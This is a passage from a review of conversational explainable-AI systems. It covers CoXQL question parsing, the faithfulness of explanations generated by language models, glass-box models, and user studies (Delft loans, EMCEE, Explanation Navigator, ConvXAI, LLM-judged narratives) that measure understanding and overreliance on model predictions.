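Wang and colleagues then assembled CoXQL, a dataset of 1,179 questions with parses. It covers 31 operations, whereas earlier systems of this kind supported at most 24. They wrote a separate set of 112 test questions by hand. They also added checks to the two-step method to correct the names and order of details and extract numbers more reliably. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on the two tests.

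| Test and language model | Guided decoding | Two steps | Two steps with added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMCheckup, Mistral 7B | 55.9 | 84.9 | – |
| LLMCheckup, Stable Beluga 2 70B | 67.2 | 88.2 | – |
| CoXQL, Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 78.8 | 87.6 |
| CoXQL, Llama 3 8B | 84.1 | 67.3 | 86.7 |
| CoXQL, Llama 3 70B | 83.2 | 68.1 | 93.8 |

The two-step method did far better than guided decoding on LLMCheckup's questions but was usually no better on CoXQL. Evidently, a method's success on one set of questions doesn't reliably predict its success on another. Increasing model size alone did not help much. Llama 3 70B did about as well as the 8B version until the researchers added the checks, which raised the 70B model's score by more than 25 points.

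The language models still got details wrong. One of the CoXQL questions was "Top 3 important features for id 3!", almost the same as the doctor's question about patient 81. None of the parses that Wang and colleagues print for it is entirely correct. With guided decoding, the models tended to get the number of features right but add an explanation method the user had not named. CoXQL also leaves out questions that combine several operations, which were the hardest for TalkToModel.

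Since then, tool calling has let systems handle combined questions without a grammar, as in the Explainability Assistant's test. The language models in these studies are older or cheaper than the best ones now available, so a new system could probably do better. But none of the tests measures the full path from question to reply. The scores for the Explainability Assistant and SimXAI both cover the choice of function, but the first leaves out the reply's wording and the second leaves out the function's arguments.

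### Explanations with no method behind them

A language model can write a reason without using explanation tools. For its plain-language explanations, InterroLang passed the text to a separate language model, which wrote a justification for the classifier's label. For an offensive tweet, the justification might be that it contains insults about somebody's body.

Ten students rated InterroLang's answers and liked these justifications best. They rated the justifications helpful 62.5% of the time, compared with 42% for word scores and 27% for counterfactual explanations. In another test, six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, guessed a classifier's label after reading explanations. They were right 94.7% of the time when they had used a justification and 91.4% when they had used word scores.

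The high accuracy does not show that the justifications gave the classifier's real reasons. The language model needs the label to write a justification, and a text arguing that a tweet is offensive reveals that label. Readers could therefore guess the label correctly even if the classifier had relied on a hashtag that the justification never mentioned.

The same problem would arise with loans. A language model given an applicant's details and the decision "refused" will probably mention low savings, whether or not the bank's model uses savings. If it were told "approved" instead, it could find strengths in the same application.

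LLMCheckup's self-explanations come from the model that gave the original answer. The model generates each explanation as new text, which need not describe the calculations that led to the answer, so an explanation from the same model is not necessarily more trustworthy.

This approach requires few resources, works for almost any question and produces readable text. But it leaves nothing to compare the text with, so nobody can measure narrative faithfulness. A more careful system could test the explanation. If the text gives low savings as the reason for a decision, software can raise the savings, rerun the loan model and check whether the prediction changes.

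### Reading a glass-box model directly

If a model is simple enough to write out, a language model can receive the whole thing as text. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues did this in 2023 with additive models, which give each feature its own graph and add up the values. A loan model of this kind might be

$$\text{risk score}=b+f_1(\text{income})+f_2(\text{savings})+f_3(\text{age})$$

where *b* is a fixed starting value and each *f* is one of the graphs. As text, the graph for savings could read: under 500, add 0.8; from 500 to 2,000, add 0.1; over 2,000, subtract 0.6. An applicant with savings of 400 who asks about having 3,000 instead can learn that the score would fall by 1.4, whatever their income and age.

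Explainer fidelity is not a concern here as long as the text is complete, because no explanation method has to approximate the model. The language model could also answer questions about the model as a whole, such as whether an older applicant ever gets a worse score. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) similarly proposes pairing a decision tree for loans with a language model that justifies the tree's decisions in conversation.

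But the language model can misread the text. In ECHO's heart disease case, a function returned the complete decision tree, and the language model used it to list factors behind a patient's prediction. When the user then asked about a blood pressure of 110, ECHO ran the tree and the prediction changed to no risk, with 93% certainty. Vanbrabant and colleagues note that this should already have been apparent from the tree's structure. The language model missed it when reading the tree, which suggests that even with a glass-box model, the software should compute answers where it can instead of having the language model infer them from the text.

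The bank must also be willing to use a model this simple. A language model would have difficulty following a tree with thousands of branches and would get very little information from a neural network's weights.

### Explanations built together

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that the conversation is part of the explanation, whereas all these systems use it mainly to obtain the right one. They argue that a person's understanding depends on timing, tone and what came before, so they recommend studying the whole exchange rather than one reply. The user helps shape the explanation by interrupting, rephrasing and asking for more.

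Mathur and Desai make their case with three scenarios based on earlier studies. In one, Margaret, who is 72, uses a health app that recommends raising something with her doctor. She asks, "What did I say that worried you?" The app replies with how often she reported fatigue, her average blood pressure and a medication score of 61%. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her, and she doesn't mention them at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai would have the app explain in stages and check whether she understands.

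In another scenario, a student called Kimi makes the same algebra mistake three times and gets the same correct explanation each time. A human tutor would notice that the explanation wasn't working and try another. Tool calling could easily repeat this failure, because the same question about the same patient produces the same function call and the same numbers. The language model can explain the numbers differently, but it first has to recognise that the user is still confused.

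The scenarios illustrate the argument but don't test it. A single reply in plain words might have helped Margaret as much as a longer conversation. An experiment would have to compare the two and check what people had understood.

The remaining scenario illustrates a risk in the proposal itself. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a preference for the outdoors, so it chose family-friendly parks. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant used them afterwards to justify it. Mathur and Desai recognise that a fluent, personal reply like this may encourage too much trust. An explanation that adapts to the listener therefore needs at least as much checking as a fixed one. If the app tells Margaret about her blood pressure in five short messages instead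 of one, each one has to match the readings.

### Spoken questions

Eight years after Glass-Box, few of these systems let people ask questions aloud. LLMCheckup accepts audio, which a speech-recognition model converts to text for the language model. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this step introduces errors. If a patient number were transcribed wrongly, the software would explain the model's decision about the wrong patient. The published descriptions of the Explainability Assistant, ECHO, SimXAI and InterroLang cover only typed questions.

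Technology is no longer the main obstacle to spoken explanations. Vanbrabant and colleagues note that researchers have already built voice assistants on language models. But they doubt that speech suits explanations full of data, because it may give listeners more information than they can take in. Visitors to Glass-Box had complained about long spoken answers.

The doubt applies more to some questions than others, since a table of ten similar patients is harder to follow by ear than "Glucose mattered most." A system could speak the short answer and show the numbers on a screen, much as Glass-Box did with its transcript. The doctor could then also check the patient's number before relying on the reply.

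## Whether conversations and narratives help people decide, from 2023

Suppose a loan officer uses a model that is right about seven in ten applicants, and her bank adds a chatbot that explains the model's predictions. Researchers could test whether she likes the chatbot, understands the model better, makes more correct decisions, or follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. The last is called appropriate reliance. The usual failure is overreliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is wrong.

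A gain in one of these does not guarantee a gain in another. If the officer would decide six cases in ten correctly on her own and the model gets seven right, she could match it by always agreeing with it, without reading any explanations. But she would also repeat all of its mistakes. TalkToModel's user study tested whether people could find facts about a model, and the XAIstories surveys mostly measured whether people liked what they read, so neither could detect overreliance.

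### Health workers try the Explainability Assistant

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) gave the heart disease version of the Explainability Assistant its first trial with health workers. The study compared the assistant with a dashboard that explained the same decision tree with the same methods. The assistant's language model chose which functions to run but never received the results. Templates displayed them, so the language model could not misreport a SHAP value.

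The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers suggested dishonest use of AI or an interest only in the payment. The other five were students and practitioners in fields such as medicine, radiotherapy and public health. On five-point scales, they typically rated the assistant two points higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding. They rated the two about equally for trust and willingness to use the tool again.

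Participants' answers differed most on which feature had mattered most for one patient. Four of the five assistant users correctly named resting blood pressure, while all five dashboard users instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard shows both rankings side by side, and two participants wrote that they weren't sure which one to use. Another comparison was less fair, because assistant users were asked to describe the model and dashboard users were asked to describe the dataset.

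One participant answered that the model predicting heart disease was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat. The predictions actually came from a decision tree at most four tests deep. Someone who makes this mistake may judge a prediction by how well the chatbot writes. A dashboard avoids this confusion because it has no language model, but all three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined a dashboard with chat. Nobody in the study had to accept or reject a prediction, so it provides no evidence about whether people would rely on the predictions.

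### Talking about explanations of pictures

In a larger study, *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use what they had learned from a conversation. Their chatbot, EMCEE, answers questions about an explanation already on the screen, such as what the colours in a SHAP picture mean or whether the method can be wrong. EMCEE is a language model that can also read images, and it does not run explanation methods. The researchers trained it further on conversations it had generated itself, after another model had removed answers that seemed false.

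The 60 participants had never done XAI research. They saw pictures that three image classifiers had labelled identically, with an explanation of each classifier's decision, and chose the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new pictures. Then 20 talked with EMCEE, 20 talked with the chatbot it was built from, and 20 reread the material for 15 minutes, about as long as the average conversation. Afterwards, everyone made the choices again. The table averages the results over four explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

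| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% |
| Original chatbot | 46% | 54% |
| Rereading | 45% | 47% |

Extra time with the same material was not enough for the rereading group. The gain with EMCEE was largest for SHAP, from 48% to 80%, but only five people in each group saw each method.

These choices resemble a real decision, since developers have to choose between models. But Zhang and colleagues picked pictures for which the more accurate classifier had the more sensible explanation, so that anyone who understood the explanations could choose correctly. They did this to test understanding, and they acknowledge that explanations don't always contain information about which classifier is more accurate. Outside the experiment, a poor classifier could also have a sensible explanation, and someone who had learned to trust sensible explanations would choose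 it.

Trust in the explanations rose with all four methods, by 0.65 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Yet when annotators checked 30 of EMCEE's answers, they rated only about 83% factually correct. The study did not measure whether people trusted the wrong answers less than the right ones.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also understand everything an explanation shows and still draw false conclusions from it. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about Alex, who had applied for a higher credit card limit and received a score of 31 from a model. The participants saw SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation and a set of curves that each showed how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

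For each explanation, the researchers asked which features had mattered most, whether a certain feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. None of the explanations could answer all four questions, but participants rarely noticed. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves, for example by picking the steepest. But a steep curve for savings shows only that changing savings would change the score a lot. If Alex's savings are average, they may have contributed almost nothing to the score of 31. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves applied to other people, much as Glass-Box's visitors had applied an explanation of one case to similar ones.

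Access to more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. When participants could see all three explanations together, they tended to keep using their favourite and treat the others as confirmation. The researchers then gave them a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation method, as most current systems do. Many misreadings remained because the chatbot did not tell people what was wrong with their interpretation of the first explanation.

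Explanation Navigator adds a check on whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. Its developers described what each explanation method shows, how it works and what users cannot conclude from it, and a language model compares the question with the relevant description. If someone looking at the curves asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains that each curve varies one feature and does not measure how much that feature contributed to the current score. It then runs SHAP to answer the question.

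To test it, the researchers recruited people online and kept 316 valid responses. Participants saw either SHAP values or curves. A third received only the explanation, a third also used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Explanation Navigator. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people answered those six correctly.

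| What participants had used | SHAP values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the full version of the chatbot, people did about 13 percentage points better on the four questions that had an answer, for both explanation types. This suggests that the chatbot did not simply teach them to answer "cannot tell" more often. Practice may account for some of the gain, since chatbot users spent six or seven minutes asking questions and the first group did nothing equivalent. Practice is less likely to explain the full version's advantage over the one that only pointed out limits, because those two groups spent similar amounts of time.

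The correction worked, at least on a test taken straight afterwards, though people still missed more than a third of the questions that had no answer. The online study did not include an ordinary chatbot, so only the nine interviews support the finding that ordinary conversation leaves misreadings in place. No one made a loan decision, either. A loan officer who knows that SHAP values can't show what would happen if savings rose avoids one mistake but may still accept a wrong prediction.

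### A chatbot for revising abstracts

ConvXAI (2023) helps researchers revise the abstract of a scientific paper. One of its language models labels each sentence as background, purpose, method, finding or other, and another scores how closely the style matches abstracts from a chosen conference. A chatbot explains the labels and scores in ten ways, for instance by showing similar published sentences or rewriting a sentence so that it gets another label.

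The chatbot's developers compared it with a version that put the same explanations behind buttons. Thirteen people tried both and rated the chatbot better for understanding the feedback, at 4.07 against 3.69 out of 5. Nine preferred it for improving their writing. Several found the buttons overwhelming. One participant liked that asking questions slowed things down and left time to think about what needed explaining.

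Eight of the thirteen returned to rewrite two abstracts each, one with the chatbot and one with the buttons. With the chatbot, they changed more of the text and submitted about twice as many drafts for scoring. They also rated it a point higher for improving their writing. But a professional editor, scoring out of ten, saw little difference in the abstracts. For language, the originals got 6.5, the chatbot versions 6.38, and the button versions 6.5. For structure, both sets of rewrites got 6.63 and the originals 6.5.

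The software's scores barely correlated with the editor's (−0.03 for language and −0.12 for structure, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Participants could therefore follow the advice, understand the reasons for it and raise their scores without writing a better abstract. With only sixteen rewrites and one editor, who was not an expert in every field covered, the study can't establish whether ConvXAI improves writing. But it shows why a study needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the model being explained.

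### Ten loan applications at TU Delft

The most direct test of reliance on a conversational system began as a master's thesis. Aishwarya (2023) randomly assigned 245 people to four groups in *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* reports the same four groups, with matching sizes and averages, and adds a fifth, for a total of 306 people. The two publications therefore describe one study and do not independently confirm each other.

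Participants judged ten loan applicants, each described by 11 features. They first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. Then they saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. The model was right about seven of the ten. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also had to look at least twice at explanations, which included SHAP values, counterfactual explanations and what-if tests. Each of these groups had a different interface:

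- a dashboard with a tab for each method;
- a chatbot that people operated with buttons and menus;
- a similar chatbot that also compared the model's reasons with the three features the participant had called most important;
- a chatbot running on GPT-4, to which people could type anything.

Two of the measures concern cases where the participant and the model disagreed at first. Suppose that the participant was wrong and the model was right in some of these cases, and that the participant switched in *a* of them and refused to in *b*. In others, the participant was right and the model was wrong. The participant kept the correct answer in *c* of those and gave it up in *d*. Then

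$$\text{good advice accepted}=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \text{bad advice resisted}=\frac{c}{c+d}$$

A person with perfect judgment would score 1 on both. Someone who always followed the model would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never followed it would score the reverse. The table shows the average for each group.

| Measure | Prediction only | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Adapted chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
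|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Good advice accepted | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Bad advice resisted | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and the differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. People who had seen only the prediction kept a correct answer against bad advice 57% of the time, compared with 11% for those who had the GPT-4 chatbot. This measure is based on at most three decisions per person, but the drop was significant in all four groups with explanations.

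No group reached the 70% accuracy that a person would have achieved by always agreeing with the model. Following the model is therefore a reasonable strategy for a participant who can't tell which predictions are wrong. The explanations were supposed to help people identify those predictions, but there is no sign that they did. The GPT-4 group also took longer, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 minutes for people without explanations.

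The abstract of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* says the conversational interface gave users a better understanding than the dashboard did, but the study's test did not support this. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other explanation groups on the only objective measure of understanding, which compared the three features people said had guided their decision with the model's SHAP ranking. That measure is questionable because a loan officer who understood how much weight the model gave to income, but thought it was too much, would score badly on it.

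Aishwarya found no significant difference between the dashboard and the button chatbot in understanding, trust or reliance. The adapted chatbot, meant to make people question both the model and themselves, made no significant difference either.

### Narratives read by language models

Lukassen and colleagues ran a similar test of narratives, but with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of people. A model forecast one French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks, based mainly on the seven weeks before. The two language models wrote narratives from the SHAP values, in at most six bullet points and 200 words. They also acted as judges. They received the data for a week, with or without a narrative, then answered a question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five experiments produced 2,730 judgments.

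| Experiment and task | Correct without a narrative | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How far off is the forecast? | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. The same task, with a placebo test added | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3. How would the forecast change if three features changed? | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. How far off is it, after five solved examples? | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5. Is the forecast reliable? Normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
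| 5. Is the forecast reliable? Altered data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the fourth experiment, the narratives accompanied only the solved examples. None of the small gains in the table was statistically significant, and the only significant change in accuracy was the drop in the last row.

In the first experiment, the judges sorted the forecast's error into one of four bands, from under 5% to 30% or more. Their average confidence was 3.33 when they saw only the forecast and its features. It rose to 3.81 when they also received the SHAP values and the model's accuracy statistics, and to 3.92 when they received the narrative as well. Most of the rise came from the structured data, and the 0.11 added by the narrative was not significant.

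The task may have been too hard for any explanation to help. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 were off by 5% to 15%, so a judge that chose this band every time would have been right 48.3% of the time. No condition reached that in the first, second or fourth experiments, which all used the same kind of question. SHAP values show how the model arrived at a forecast, which may reveal very little about how far off the forecast will be. Results also varied between experiments. Judges with the SHAP values, the statistics and a genuine narrative scored 39.2% in the first experiment and 47.9% in the second, on the same task. That gap is larger than any of the supposed effects in those two experiments.

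### A narrative about the wrong week

The second experiment tested whether a narrative's content matters or only its presence. All the judges received the features, SHAP values and accuracy statistics. Some also received the right narrative, while others received a placebo, which the researchers made by shuffling the narratives so that each was paired with the wrong week.

| Text shown | Correct | Average confidence |
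|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Right narrative | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Narrative about another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

A narrative about the wrong week raised the judges' confidence nearly as much as one about the right week. They could see the correct figures and could have noticed that the text didn't match them, which should have lowered their confidence.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text causes the rise, but their results support this only tentatively. The increase was significant with the right narrative and just missed the usual threshold with the placebo (*p* = 0.051). The difference between the two narratives was not significant either, which doesn't prove that they had the same effect. The average increase with the placebo was about two thirds of that with the right narrative, so the content could still account for the rest.

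### Forecasts from impossible weeks

For the fifth experiment, the researchers altered the data to make the model forecast badly. They lowered the household's recorded use in the weeks before cold-season forecasts and raised it before warm-season ones. A January forecast might then be based on consumption typical of August. They reran the model and SHAP on the altered data, and the language models wrote new narratives from the results. The judges had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

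The judges recognised 30% of the altered cases as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with them. They also became slightly less likely to reject normal forecasts. The narratives seem to have made them more willing to call any forecast reliable, which did little harm with normal data but considerable harm with altered data.

This could happen even when the narrative was faithful to the explanation and the explanation was faithful to the model. SHAP explained what the model did with the strange numbers, and the narratives presented that explanation, generally without warning that the numbers were strange. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 presumably know that French households use more electricity in winter. Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a separate warning before the narrative when an input falls outside the range of the training data. Ordinary software could do this check.

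All five experiments used language models as judges, which limits what they show. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can already read a table of SHAP values, so a prose version gives them little new information. A person who can't read the table might gain much more. The models' confidence is also just a number they generate on request. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be misled even more easily, because fluent writing tends to sway them, but did not test this. Both language models are well behind current ones, which might be better at noticing a January that looks like August. The experiments are a good reason to run the altered-data test on people, but they give little indication of what the result would be.

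### Why people accept wrong predictions

There is better evidence from people. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study accepted more of GPT-4o's wrong predictions when stories accompanied them, though there are several possible explanations for this.

Fluent writing may make overreliance worse, but it can't be the whole cause. In the Delft study, the GPT-4 chatbot group had the lowest score for resisting bad advice, but a dashboard of charts with short standard descriptions had already lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.29. More than half of the total drop therefore occurred without any conversation. The GPT-4 group is also harder to compare with the others because the researchers added it as a follow-up outside their registered plan.

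People may also trust a model more because they feel in control of the explanation. ConvXAI's users valued being able to adjust the answers, and all thirteen made adjustments. In the Delft study, everyone who received explanations could choose which ones to look at, so the study can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the explanations. An experiment could do that by letting one group choose and showing another group the same explanations without a choice.

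If the presence of text were enough to increase reliance, even an irrelevant paragraph would do so. The placebo experiment provides some evidence for this, but the effect was small, the readers were language models, and the experiment measured confidence rather than acceptance of a wrong answer.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* suggests that a possible cause of overreliance is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more thoroughly than they do. A participant who has seen SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation and a decision path may feel that she has checked the model's work. This could explain overreliance among users of both the dashboard and the chatbots. The misreadings that Xuan and colleagues recorded are examples of such an illusion, but nobody has yet tested whether correcting them reduces overreliance.

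Another, simpler reason may be that most of these explanations describe how a model reached its prediction, and a wrong prediction can be explained as clearly as a right one. "Low savings raised the predicted risk" is equally true of an applicant who will default and one who will repay. To catch the mistake, the loan officer needs information that the model lacks or has misused, such as a new job that starts next month.

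This would also reconcile the Delft results with the studies that found gains. TalkToModel's participants had to find a fact that the system could supply. EMCEE's users chose between classifiers whose explanations, by design, revealed which was better. Explanation Navigator's users answered questions about the explanation. In each case, a person who understood the explanation could answer correctly. The Delft participants had to judge whether a prediction was true, and the explanations they received mostly lacked the information they needed to do so.

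Researchers often recommend making people think before they see the model's answer. In the Delft study, participants had to decide first and earned a five-pence bonus for each correct final decision. Even so, when the model was wrong and explanations were on the screen, most of those who had been right at first abandoned their correct answer.
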